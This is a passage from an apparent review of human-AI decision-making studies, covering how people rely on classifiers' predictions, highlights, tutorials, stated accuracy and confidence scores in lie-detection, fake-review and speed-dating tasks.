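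Each of 2,040 readers judged one statement and knew that half of all the statements were false. Without help, they accused only 19% of writers of lying and were right 46.5% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from guessing. A classifier built on BERT, a language model from Google, was right 66.9% of the time. When readers always saw its prediction, they accused 30% of writers and were right 56.5% of the time. Even then, they accused only 40% of the writers whose statements the classifier labelled as lies.

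Another group could buy the prediction for five pence, and 31% did. These buyers accused the writer in 85% of the cases where the classifier predicted a lie, more than twice the rate among people who saw the prediction without asking. To check whether buyers were more suspicious people in general, von Schenk and colleagues let a further group request the prediction but told them it was unavailable. People who requested it accused 28% of writers, compared with 21% among those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). General suspicion therefore explains little of the buyers' behaviour. People who pay for advice may already be inclined to trust it, and paying may also make them feel more committed to using it.

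This classifier erred mostly by labelling true statements as lies. It detected 81% of the lies but recognised only 53% of the true statements, so buyers who followed it closely also made many false accusations. Overall accuracy gives false accusations and missed lies equal weight, although the difference matters a great deal to the people accused.

### Confident accusations

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) tested whether people accept an accusation of lying more readily when an AI system reports higher confidence. Their analysis covers 373 people, who each rated ten statements about events such as a car accident or an operation. For each statement, they saw the verdict and confidence of a fictitious lie detector that was either 54% or 89% accurate.

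People followed the more accurate detector more closely but performed worse than it. Loconte and colleagues measured performance as the chance that a randomly chosen true statement is rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie, so guessing scores 0.5. The accurate detector scored 0.90, and people who used it scored 0.76. The poor detector scored 0.54, and people who used it scored 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance.

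People disagreed with the detector mostly when it labeled a statement deceptive. When the accurate detector did this, people rated the statement an average of 17 points more truthful than the detector did, on a 100-point scale. When it labeled a statement truthful, they rated the statement only 3 points less truthful than it did. The gap also grew as the detector's predictions of deception became more confident, which the researchers interpret as a rejection of confident accusations. They suggest that people assume honesty by default and are wary of the social consequences of calling someone a liar.

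The measure itself may produce part of this pattern. Someone who ignores the detector and rates every statement 60 out of 100 for truthfulness will be 15 points away from a low-confidence accusation at 45 and 55 points away from a high-confidence one at 5. To show that the detector's confidence makes people less likely to follow its verdict, an experiment would need to collect their rating of each statement before they saw the verdict, or include a comparison group that never saw one.

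## Teaching people the model's patterns beforehand

In the 2019 review experiment by Lai and Tan, crowdworkers had only three practice reviews to work out what the highlighted words indicated. Lai and colleagues tested whether tutorials would help by teaching people some of the classifier's patterns and then asking them to judge 20 new reviews.

### Copying people and finding what they miss

Lai and colleagues distinguish two uses of machine learning, "emulating" and "discovering". In emulating, a model learns from answers that people supply, such as the names of objects in photographs. Its users can already do the task, so explaining the model mainly helps developers find faults. In discovering, a model learns from what happened, such as whether a defendant committed a crime on bail or whether a reviewer had stayed at the hotel they reviewed, and it can pick up patterns that people have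 never noticed or find strange. The difference is one of degree, since a novice may still learn something from a model that copies experts.

The link between "Chicago" and fake reviews is a pattern the model discovered, and few readers would guess why it exists from seeing the word highlighted. Lai and colleagues hoped that people who understood such patterns could apply them and also notice where they fail. For example, "Chicago" in a review of a New York hotel might be part of a real traveller's comparison.

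### Guidelines and example reviews

One tutorial was a page of six guidelines, which the researchers summarised from earlier papers on fake reviews. According to the guidelines, deceptive reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, and contain more emotional words, verbs and superlatives. Genuine reviews use more concrete language, especially about space, with words such as "small" and "bathroom". Participants had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds.

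The other tutorials used ten reviews from the training data. Participants first guessed whether each review was genuine. They then saw the right answer, the classifier's answer and the ten words in the review that were most important to the classifier, with green for "genuine" and red for "deceptive". In one fake review, "Chicago", "my" and "will" were red, while "on", "that" and "very" were green. Participants saw no explanation for these associations.

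The researchers chose the ten reviews in three ways. The simplest was at random. The other two methods begin by giving each word j an importance score:

I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

Here W_ij is the size of the word's weight in training review i, or zero if the word is not among the ten highlighted there. Words with large weights in many reviews score highest. The square root reduces the advantage of frequent words, so a word highlighted in 100 reviews scores only ten times as high as a word highlighted with the same weight in one review.

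SP-LIME, a method from the developers of LIME, tries to cover as many important words as possible. It looks for a set S of at most ten reviews that maximises

Σ_j 1(W_ij > 0 for some review i in S) · I_j

The symbol 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A word highlighted in any of the chosen reviews therefore adds its importance to the total only once, even if it is highlighted in several of them.

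Lai and colleagues designed the third method around spaced repetition, the finding that people remember material better if they meet it again after a gap. It maximises

Σ_j 1(max{k : W_kj > 0} − min{k : W_kj > 0} ≥ 3) · I_j

where k is a review's position in the tutorial. A word counts only if its first and last highlighted appearances are at least three positions apart. If "Chicago" is highlighted in the second and fifth reviews, it counts. If it is highlighted only in the second and fourth, it does not.

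Finding the best set under either rule would mean comparing an enormous number of combinations. For SP-LIME, a computer can instead keep adding whichever review raises the total most, and the result is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible total. The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a review never adds more to the total after other reviews have joined the set than it would have before. Spaced repetition does not meet this condition, because a review that adds nothing by itself can raise the total when another review repeats its words.

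Before the main experiments, the researchers watched 16 engineering students think aloud as they used the tutorials. All eight who had read the guidelines remembered and applied a couple of them. Of the twelve who had seen examples, seven relied on memorising words or matching patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All twelve were confused about why a word counted as deceptive or not, and made up their own reasons.

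### Tutorials without further help

Experiment 1 randomly assigned 480 crowdworkers to six groups of 80. One group received no tutorial, and four each received either the guidelines or one of the three sets of examples. The last group read the guidelines, studied the spaced-repetition examples and then read the guidelines again. Participants had no help while judging the 20 test reviews.

Participants averaged about 60% accuracy after a tutorial. Every tutorial group did better than the group without one, but the difference was statistically significant only for random examples (p = 0.007) and guidelines (p = 0.02). The difference for the combination was not quite significant (p = 0.10).

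The tutorials did not differ significantly from one another. Lai and colleagues had predicted that examples would beat guidelines, that chosen examples would beat random ones, and that the combination would do best, but the results supported none of these predictions. Because the groups were the same size, the p-values even imply that random examples had the highest average. However, I roughly calculate that a difference between two tutorials had to be about five percentage points to be significant, so the experiment could have missed a smaller advantage.

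Participants' opinions of the tutorials did not match their results. About 74% of those who had a tutorial called it useful. For the combination, the figure was 90%, although its effect on accuracy was not significant. Random examples had the clearest effect on accuracy, but participants rated them significantly less useful than the guidelines or the combination. Rules in plain English may feel more instructive than a list of coloured words, even if they don't help people judge reviews better.

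### Coloured highlights after a tutorial

Lai and colleagues suspected that people could not remember enough of the patterns. In Experiment 2, they gave the combined tutorial to 480 new participants and varied the help people had while judging the test reviews:

- no help
- unsigned highlights, which marked the ten most important words in shades of blue
- signed highlights, which marked them in green or red to show their direction
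- signed highlights and the predicted label
- signed highlights, the predicted label and the guidelines
- all of these and a statement that the model was about 86% accurate

Unsigned highlights did not differ significantly from no help (p = 0.67). This suggests that the tutorial had not taught people much about individual words. Someone who remembered that "Chicago" and "my" pointed to a fake review could have used the blue highlights without being told again which way each word pointed.

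Signed highlights raised accuracy to about 70%, significantly higher than with no help or with unsigned highlights (p < 0.001 for both). Adding the predicted label, the guidelines and the accuracy statement did not significantly raise it further. The type of help explained 23% of the variation in people's accuracy, whereas the type of tutorial (including no tutorial) explained only 3% in Experiment 1.

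The best result was still not clearly better than in the 2019 study, where people reached almost 75% without a full tutorial. Lai and colleagues conclude that the tutorials are useful mainly because they let people do about as well with signed highlights as with the label, and so keep more control over the decision.

The experiment cannot establish this benefit, because everyone in it had a tutorial. Untrained people might also have done as well with signed highlights as with labels. People who go by the dominant colour are also following the model fairly closely, even without seeing its label.

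Lai and colleagues also note that 26 of the 320 people with signed highlights (8%) scored higher than the classifier on their 20 reviews, compared with only 2 of 480 in Experiment 1. They see this as a hopeful sign that people and models could do better together than a model alone. But luck could explain much of the 8%. If a person is right 70% of the time and the classifier 86%, and their mistakes are independent, the person will score higher on about 7% of 20-review sets.

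### Why the less accurate model taught more

The highlights in the first two experiments came from a linear support vector machine, the same kind of simple classifier as in the 2019 study. It was 86.3% accurate on the test reviews. In Experiment 3, Lai and colleagues compared it with BERT, a neural network that uses a word's context and was 90.9% accurate.

Another 480 people judged the reviews while seeing one of three kinds of highlights but no predicted label. Half of them first took a tutorial with spaced-repetition examples based on the same kind of highlights.

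- **Support vector machine:** signed highlights based on the classifier's own weights.
- **BERT with LIME:** signed highlights that LIME produced for BERT's predictions.
- **BERT attention:** unsigned highlights based on how much weight BERT gives each word when it combines information from the review. These values are never negative, so they cannot show a direction.

People did best with highlights from the support vector machine, less well with BERT with LIME, and worst with BERT attention. All three pairwise differences were significant (p < 0.001). The tutorials also helped (p < 0.001), which Experiment 2 could not have shown. The kind of highlight explained 13% of the variation in accuracy and the tutorial 5%. Even with a tutorial and the best highlights, people were right only about 70% of the time. Yet 85% of people given the support vector machine's tutorial called it useful, a significantly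 higher share than for either BERT tutorial.

The LIME group provides the fairer test of the two models, because BERT's attention highlights are unsigned while the simple model's are signed, which partly confounds that comparison. One likely reason for the simple model's advantage is that a support vector machine gives a word such as "Chicago" the same weight in every review, so what people learn from one review applies to the next. In BERT, a word's importance can change with the sentence around it. LIME also only approximates BERT, so its explanations may miss some of what makes BERT more accurate.

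The result concerns models as sources of explanations, not as advisers. If participants had seen predicted labels, BERT's would have been right more often.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, found further evidence that people learn more from simple models. They paid 173 crowdworkers $20 each for a 90-minute session with the same collection of reviews. Participants guessed what a model would predict, then edited the review to make the model less confident. They could not change what the review said about the stay, but could, for instance, replace "My husband and I" with "We". During 20 training reviews, most groups saw highlights that updated as they typed. Ten test reviews, mixed in with the training reviews, had no highlights.

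The researchers also trained a simple linear model to imitate BERT's answers and used its weights to explain BERT. One group saw these weights as highlights. Another group saw the highlights and a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each answer.

| What people saw while learning about BERT | Guessed BERT's answer | Fall in BERT's confidence on test reviews | Answers reversed on test reviews |
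|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| LIME highlights | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients, another method for highlighting single predictions | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| Highlights from the simple imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| The same highlights and the word list | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

On the test reviews, which had no highlights, only the group that had seen the word list did significantly better at editing than the group without explanations. But it was no better at guessing BERT's answers. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations without understanding how a model combines them. Changing a few words requires only the associations, while predicting a label requires weighing all the evidence in a review.

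### Turning word cues into readable descriptions

Participants in the 2020 study repeatedly asked why a word counted as deceptive. Lai and colleagues thought future tutorials should explain this, but considered the explanations hard to automate. Researchers have since used language models to generate them.

In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a simple classifier ten times on different portions of the Chicago reviews and kept the 30 words that were strongly predictive every time. They asked four language models what patterns might explain these words and combined the answers into nine descriptions. One description, for "hotel", "Chicago" and "millennium", was that deceptive reviews often use generic terms and prominent place or brand names. Another, for "location", "street", "river" and "Michigan", was that genuine reviews often mention concrete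 geography and local landmarks.

A plausible description can still be wrong, so the researchers tested whether the descriptions helped the language models classify reviews. Accuracy rose by two to five percentage points for all four models. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, for example, improved from 66.9% to 69.6%. When it wrote descriptions without the word list, its accuracy fell to 60%, or 63% if it was first given 60 labelled reviews. The classifier's words therefore seem to contain information that the language model could not easily find without them.

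This check used the same Chicago reviews that the words came from. A stronger test used 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. A classifier trained on the Chicago reviews labelled 74.0% of these 480 correctly when it used words alone, and 77.9% when it also used scores for how well each review fitted the descriptions. The word "Chicago" helps little with a Houston hotel, but the broader pattern still applies, because fake reviews of Houston hotels tend to name Houston.

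Qu and colleagues also report an experiment with 220 crowdworkers who had to detect fake reviews without a model's help. Those who received the descriptions did significantly better than those who saw only the predictive words. Qu and colleagues then interviewed eight people who had judged reviews with both kinds of explanation. All eight found the highlighted words confusing without the descriptions. Seven accepted some descriptions and rejected others, depending on whether the descriptions matched their own ideas about fake reviews. Qu and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, but matching people's ideas is not evidence that a description is correct, especially on a task where those ideas are usually unreliable.

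In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had a language model use labelled reviews and summaries of research papers to describe patterns in reviews. One description said that genuine reviews tend to mention both good and bad aspects of a stay. Some of the 60 participants, chosen at random, saw three of the descriptions while they judged whether reviews were genuine. Accuracy was 64.6% with the descriptions and 57.1% without them (p = 0.04). Everyone who saw the descriptions found them helpful, and more than 40% found them very or extremely helpful.

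In both experiments, the comparison group had no written guidelines. The six guidelines from 2020, which came from published research, had also brought people to about 60% without further help. Finding out whether a language model's descriptions teach people more than these guidelines would require an experiment that compares the two directly.

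## Telling people how accurate the model is, and letting them see

Developers can try to explain how a model reaches its answers with tutorials and highlighted words, and they can also state how often it has been right. In the 2019 hotel review experiment, people did best when they saw the model's label and its true accuracy of about 87%. But a figure like this comes from test data, and the model may do better or worse on the cases people use it for. Yin and colleagues used their speed-dating task to test how much a stated accuracy affects people's reliance on a model, and how much of that effect remains after they have seen the model's record for themselves.

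### Before and after the halfway screen

The 1,994 participants in Experiment 1 gave an answer for each date, then saw the model's answer and could revise their own. Each profile included the dater's age and field of study, what they valued in a partner, and how they had rated the other person. Some participants read nothing about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of speed daters, and saw a reminder with every prediction. Some participants could also earn a bonus for correct answers, but the bonus made no detectable difference.

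Participants never learned whether any single answer was right. Halfway through the 40 dates, a screen showed them their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%.

Over the first 20 dates, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people told that it was 60% or 70% accurate, or told nothing about its accuracy. Hardly any differences within either group were significant. The table shows how strongly the stated accuracy affected each measure.

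| Measure | Effect size, first 20 dates | Effect size, last 20 dates |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Reported trust | 0.049 | 0.008 |

These effect sizes, called eta squared, measure the share of the variation among participants that is associated with the stated accuracy. For switching, that share fell from 6.1% before the halfway screen to 1.4% afterwards. Nearly all the rest comes from other differences between people and from chance. Eta squared is based on squared differences, so a fall of about three-quarters means the gaps between the groups shrank by roughly half, if people within each group varied as much as before.

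The remaining effect was statistically significant but hard to see in any single comparison. Over the last 20 dates, no two conditions differed significantly in agreement. Only five pairs differed in switching, and four of those compared a claim of 60% with one of 90% or 95%.

Twenty dates are a small sample. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer right in about 13% of such samples, so a score of 80% is weak evidence against a 90% accuracy measured on a large data set. Still, people have good reason to give weight to what they see if the new cases may differ from the test data. Yin and colleagues consider this desirable when the two do differ, but warn that an unlucky start could make people distrust an accurate model.

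### When the record contradicts the claim

Experiment 2 tested whether the result depended on the observed accuracy of 80%. Yin and colleagues told some of 757 new participants that the model was 60% accurate and the others that it was 90% accurate. The model then got 55% of the first 20 dates right for some participants and all 20 right for the others. The 55% and 100% groups judged different dates, so the researchers compared the 60% and 90% claims only within each group.

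Before the halfway screen, the higher claim increased switching in both groups. After the screen, it still increased switching when the model had been right every time (p < 0.001), but had no detectable effect when the model had been right 55% of the time (p = 0.52).

People had good reason to disregard a claim of 90% accuracy after seeing the model get 11 of 20 predictions right, because a model that accurate would do that badly in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such samples. A perfect score is equally strong evidence against a claim of 60%, because a model with that accuracy would get all 20 right in fewer than 1 in 20,000 samples. If people had weighed the evidence evenly, the claim should have lost most of its influence in both groups. Perhaps people rarely follow a model they have seen do little better than a coin toss, whatever its developers claim, so the claim can make little difference.

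In Experiment 3, 1,042 participants read a claim that the model was 50% or 90% accurate, then saw it get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. On the last 20 dates, people switched more often after seeing a better record, whichever claim they had read (p < 0.001 for both). The effect on agreement was weaker but also significant.

The stated accuracy still mattered in this experiment after the halfway screen, even for people who had seen an accuracy of 55%. Yin and colleagues suggest that it mattered here and not in Experiment 2 because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%. With only two possible answers, a stated accuracy of 50% also means that the model is no better than guessing. Experiment 2 is therefore better evidence that stated accuracy has little influence after people see a model perform poorly than that it has none.

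### Comparing the model with oneself

Yin and colleagues then looked for the rule by which people updated their trust. They considered three possibilities:

- People trust the model more if it did better than its stated accuracy, and less if it did worse.
- People trust the model more if its stated accuracy is higher than their own score on the first 20 dates, and less if it is lower.
- People trust the model more if its observed accuracy is higher than their own score, and less if it is lower.

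Experiment 1 is evidence against the idea that people compare a model's stated accuracy with the accuracy they observe. If they did, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate should have followed it less after seeing it fall short. Instead, agreement with the model rose significantly in all ten conditions. Switching rose too, although the increase was not significant in three of the four conditions with these high claims.

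To separate the other two rules, the researchers looked at 176 people whose own score was above the model's stated accuracy of 60% or 70% but below its observed accuracy of 80%. Their switch fractions rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the condition, and the increase was significant in the two conditions with a stated accuracy of 60%. This fits the rule that people compare their own score with the model's observed accuracy. If they had compared it with the stated accuracy, they should have followed the model less.

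The results of Experiment 2 mostly fit this rule. The exception was people who had read that the model was 90% accurate, seen it score 55%, and scored even lower themselves. Under the rule, they should have followed the model more, but neither their switching nor their reported trust rose. The large gap between the model's stated and observed accuracy may have made them suspicious of it, even though it was more accurate than they were.

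The evidence for the rule is suggestive at best. The analysis was exploratory, and the halfway screen put the two scores side by side, which encouraged people to compare them. In Experiment 1, only 68 of the 1,994 participants did at least as well as the model, so the rule predicted more trust for almost everyone. People might also have relied on the model more in the second half because they were tired or had got used to it. Every participant saw the screen, so the experiment cannot rule this out.

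The increase seems to conflict with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. One difference is that the halfway screen gave only totals, so people never saw a particular mistake. But Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, found that reliance can rise even when people see each mistake. They had 1,511 people estimate the chance that couples would go on a second date, then revise their estimates after seeing a model's. In each of two experiments, participants who learned the true outcome after each couple gave the model's advice about 0.3 standard deviations more weight than those who didn't.

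Their accuracy improved only slightly, and the improvement was statistically significant in just one of the two experiments. Feedback made people more likely to go beyond the model's estimate (21% of cases, compared with 8% without feedback) and also more likely to move away from it (7%, compared with 3%). Ahn and colleagues describe this as trusting the model too much and too little at the same time. But people may instead have learned to give extreme answers, whatever they thought of the model, because they kept seeing definite outcomes (each couple either went on a second date or did not).

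Yin and colleagues recommend that people make their own predictions before they use a model, so that they can learn how accurate they are. To follow this advice, people need honest feedback on both their own accuracy and the model's. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) cites experiments in which people misjudged the system's accuracy and their own, and so failed to adjust their reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the danger "an illusion of human competence" in its subtitle.

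### A claim of 50% in the hotel review task

In the speed-dating experiments, the stated accuracy figures were true of some test data. Lai and Tan also tried false figures, telling some participants in the hotel review task that the model was about 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, although the labels came from the same classifier that was right 87% of the time.

Agreement with the labels fell only slightly as the stated accuracy fell. Even people who read that the model was 50% accurate agreed with it significantly more often than people who saw the label without an accuracy figure. Agreeing more often also made them more accurate, because the model was much better than they had been told.

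The effect disappeared when the researchers spelled out the figure. Some participants read that the model was about 50% accurate, with the explanation that it was "correct 5 out of 10 times". Their agreement was about 10% lower than that of people who read only the percentage (p < 0.001), and their accuracy was about 7% lower (p = 0.003). They did not differ significantly on either measure from people who saw no figure.

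Lai and Tan connect this with research on numeracy, which has found that lay people and even doctors struggle to interpret numbers and act on them. Participants in the experiment may not have realised that guessing between two possible answers would also give about 50% accuracy. Some may have read 50% as a mark for quality, mediocre but still worth something. "5 out of 10 times" is harder to read that way because it refers to separate labels, half of them wrong.

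The figure may also have influenced people even if they didn't understand it. People can take any number as a sign that somebody has tested the model, just as they may have taken the randomly highlighted words as a sign that its label had a basis.

A third possibility is that people felt they were guessing themselves, so they had nothing to lose by following a model that did no better than guessing. This could explain why the low accuracy figure did not put them off, but not why they followed the model more than people who saw no figure.

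The experiment doesn't show which reading is right. The longer sentence changed the format and also repeated that the model's accuracy was low, which may have been enough to lower reliance. Lai and Tan added the explanation only to claims of 50% and 60%. If they had also told people that the model was right about 87 times out of 100, they could have checked whether the wording helps people understand a figure or just makes them more cautious.

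Even with the clearer wording, people apparently still gave the label some weight. They were right on 51% of reviews without help, so if they had ignored the label, they would have agreed with it about half the time. Those who saw the label without a figure agreed with it on 64% of reviews. The rate for those who read "5 out of 10 times" was not significantly different, so the clearer wording removed the effect of the figure.

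The speed-dating results also suggest that telling people a model has low accuracy does not always make them rely on it more. In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, people told that the model was 60% or 70% accurate did not clearly follow it more than people told nothing. They had given their own answer before seeing the model's, whereas the hotel review participants answered only once, with the model's label in view. People who have already chosen an answer may need a better reason to change it.

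### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

People often have no accuracy figure for a model, or will not learn for years whether its predictions were right. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people in this situation judge a model by how often it agrees with them.

The researchers first had 315 people judge speed dates and say how confident they were. They then chose 20 dates on which people tended to be confident and at least 80% had given the same answer. That majority answer was wrong on six of the 20. In the first experiment, 301 new participants judged these dates with one of three models, which agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. All three models were right on 70% of the dates, because the researchers reversed as many wrong predictions as right ones when they varied the agreement.

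Participants then judged ten harder dates, on which all three models gave the same predictions. They received no feedback at any point. Those whose model had agreed with them most switched to its answers about half a standard deviation more often than those whose model had agreed least (p = 0.004). They also rated it as more accurate, competent and reliable, and followed it more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

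Agreement is a useful cue only for people who are good at the task. If a person is right with probability p, the model is right with probability A, and their mistakes are independent, then:

agreement = p·A + (1 − p)·(1 − A)

Someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 55% accurate model on 53% of cases and with a 95% accurate model on 77%, a clear difference. But *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) reports a later speed-dating experiment in which people were right on only 53.6% of the first 20 dates before seeing the model's answers. They would agree with the two models on about 50% and 53% of dates, a difference of less than one date in 20. Agreement is an even more misleading sign of accuracy if a model shares people's biases, because it will then agree with them most where both are wrong.

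In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 dates that the model had been right on 50% or 80% of them. From then on, its accuracy affected how often they followed it, but its earlier agreement with them had no significant overall effect. People tended to follow the 80% model more when it had agreed with them less, but this difference could have been due to chance.

Lu and Yin suggest that people who often disagree with an accurate model begin to doubt themselves, and simple arithmetic supports this doubt. Suppose a model gets 16 out of 20 dates right and a person agrees with it on only ten. That person got at most 14 right, fewer than the model. Someone who agrees with it on 16 got at least 12 right and possibly all 20. If people reasoned this way, they were comparing their own accuracy with the model's, as Yin and colleagues proposed, even though the screen did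 not show them their own score.

A third experiment tested whether reliance on the model depended on how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with it. People relied on the model less if they had disagreed with it on dates they felt sure about, but only if they had also felt sure about the dates on which they agreed. Levels of agreement differed between the conditions, so the researchers analysed only the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with the model on at most eight of the first 12 dates. This makes the result less secure, because selecting people by how they behaved during the experiment weakens the protection that random assignment gives.

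### Accuracy figures beside confidence scores

A model can also give a confidence score for each prediction, which might be more useful than an overall accuracy figure. Rechkemmer and Yin showed 1,224 people both kinds of figure. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the model got 55% or 95% of the first 20 dates right. Its confidence scores were either all between 0.5 and 0.8 or all between 0.8 and 1.

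The table shows the effects over the last 20 dates, after people had seen the model's record. Each figure is the difference between the high and low version of a factor, divided by the typical spread among people (Cohen's d).

| Factor | Belief that single predictions were right | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
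| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Higher confidence scores led people to rate the predictions as more likely to be right, but not to follow the model more. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as the model's own estimate. They also suspect that the scores anchored people's ratings, because people rated each prediction just after seeing its confidence score, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

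Each participant saw only high or only low confidence scores. The experiment therefore tested whether people follow a model more when its confidence is generally high, but not whether they can use the scores to identify its doubtful predictions, which is the main reason for showing scores.

The stated accuracy again had more influence when people had seen the model perform well. Stating an accuracy of 90% increased switching and reported trust only among people who had seen the model get 95% of the dates right. This replicates, with new participants, the pattern in Yin and colleagues' second experiment.

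### Reports that do not move

These results suggest that people steadily revise their view of a model as they see more evidence. The speed-dating experiments could not test this closely, because they compared group averages before and after one screen. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) instead collected a report after every case.

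The 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on three tasks. It was right in 30% of cases when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the right answer. They also rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

The researchers compared these ratings with those of an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

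new estimate = (S × first estimate + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

S is the number of past cases that the first estimate counts as. If a person starts at 70% and S is 10, one right answer from the AI should raise the estimate to 8/11 (about 73%), and one wrong answer should lower it to 7/11 (about 64%).

On average, people adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the ideal learner. They also carried beliefs from one task into the next. A rating ten points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting rating three to four points higher in the next, even though the AI's accuracy differed greatly between tasks.

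In *The Belief Update Gate*, published later in 2026, the same researchers reanalysed the data and found that this average described few of the individual ratings. After feedback, 67.3% of the 7,200 ratings did not change. Among those that did, the slope relating people's changes to the ideal ones was 0.949, compared with 0.494 for all ratings. People appeared to adjust by about half the ideal amount largely because the average combined ratings that did not change with ratings that changed by about the right amount.

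That does not mean people ignored two-thirds of the evidence. In the example, a right answer should raise the rating by less than three points, and the ideal steps get smaller as cases accumulate, so someone who rounds to the nearest five or ten would often report no change while still learning. The figure of 0.949 also does not show that people are nearly ideal learners once they pay attention, because leaving out every unchanged rating is bound to make the others look more responsive. Biswas and colleagues note both caveats.

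However, some people seem to have failed to learn. Participants whose ratings never moved in any of the 30 rounds began a task about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy, on average, and ended it just as far away. The others started at about the same distance and finished 21 points away. Both groups had as much reason to change their ratings, because the feedback was no less surprising for the people who never moved. Rounding may hide small changes in what people believed, but it is unlikely to explain why they were still 30 points off after ten rounds.

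The reanalysis also gives reason to doubt that steady learning explains the speed-dating results. When average switching rises after the halfway screen, everyone may have become slightly more willing to follow the model, or a minority may have changed a lot while the rest did not change. The screen also showed evidence from 20 dates at once, which may influence people who would not react to a single case. Biswas and colleagues propose testing cumulative summaries like this, but their participants saw only one result at a time.

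## Confidence scores and explanations of single predictions

An overall accuracy figure can affect how often people follow a model's predictions, but it doesn't help them decide which ones to follow. Information about each prediction, such as a confidence score or a local explanation, could help them choose.

### When a score for each case can help

Suppose a model is right on 75% of cases and a person is right on 70%. If the person knows only these two figures, they do best by copying all of the model's answers. But the model might also give a confidence score, 90% on half of the cases and 60% on the other half, that matches how often it is right. If the person is right on 70% of both halves, they do best by copying the model on the first half and using their own answers on the second. They would then be right on 80% of all cases, more than either alone.

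The reason is easiest to see in cases where the two disagree. With only two options, one of them must be right. Let c be the model's confidence score and p the person's own chance of being right on a case of this kind. If their mistakes are independent, then:

chance that the model is right when they disagree = c(1 − p) / (c(1 − p) + (1 − c)p)

This is above 50% whenever c is larger than p. For the person with a p of 70%, it is 79% when the score is 90% and 39% when the score is 60%.

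The benefit disappears if the same cases are hard for both the person and the model. Suppose the person is right on 85% of the cases where the model is confident and on 55% of the others. The person is still right on 70% overall, but the model is now more accurate than the person on both kinds of case, so the person can't do better than copying its predictions.

### Confidence scores in the income task

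Zhang and colleagues tested whether people use confidence scores in this way. Participants practised judging the incomes of 20 people from 1994 US census data and then judged 40 more. The researchers drew eight of the 40 from each of five bands of model confidence, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. Low-confidence predictions were therefore more common than in ordinary use, which lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 75%. For each case, participants made a guess, saw the information about the model that their condition provided, and submitted either their own answer or the model's. They then learned which answers were right.

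The first experiment had 72 participants, nine in each of eight conditions. Half of the participants saw the confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model is right about similar people. Half saw the model's answer, while the rest had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model without seeing its answer. Half worked with a model that they knew ignored marital status, the most important attribute.

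When participants could see the model's confidence scores, they switched to its answer more often if the score was above 80%, while lower scores made little difference. They switched about equally often at every confidence level when the scores were hidden (p < 0.001 for the difference between the two patterns). The same pattern appeared among people who could not see the answer they were accepting.

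Participants relied on the model more when it was more reliable, but their final answers were no more accurate. On their own, they were right on 65% of cases and did worse than the model at every confidence level. They usually already agreed with the model when it was confident, and their own answers were no better than the model's when it was unsure. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the participants and the model had largely the same "error boundaries", meaning they tended to err in the same cases. Knowing about marital status didn't help either, perhaps because the model without it was still 83% accurate on ordinary cases.

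In a second experiment, nine new participants saw a bar chart instead of a confidence score. Each bar showed how far one attribute, such as age or occupation, pushed the prediction towards a high or a low income. The model's confidence is low when the bars in the two directions nearly cancel out, but these participants switched about equally often at all confidence levels. They switched less often than the nine comparable people who had seen confidence scores (p < 0.001), and about as often as the nine who had seen only the predictions (p = 0.66). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups.

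With nine people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit of explanations. The researchers also recruited the explanation group separately, so this comparison was not randomized. They suspect that people without training in machine learning don't think of adding up the bars and just check whether the longest ones make sense. Being married was often the main reason for predicting a high income, and that reason sounds plausible whether the model's confidence is high or low.

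*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a larger experiment, whose statistical tests imply about 300 participants. Some people worked alone, some saw an AI's predictions, and some also saw explanations. Predictions made people slightly more confident in their answers, but there was no sign that explanations increased their confidence further. People were also right more often when they felt surer of their answers (a correlation of 0.48 within individuals). So they had some sense of how likely they were to be right, which they would need to weigh a confidence score against their own judgement.

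### Partners of equal skill

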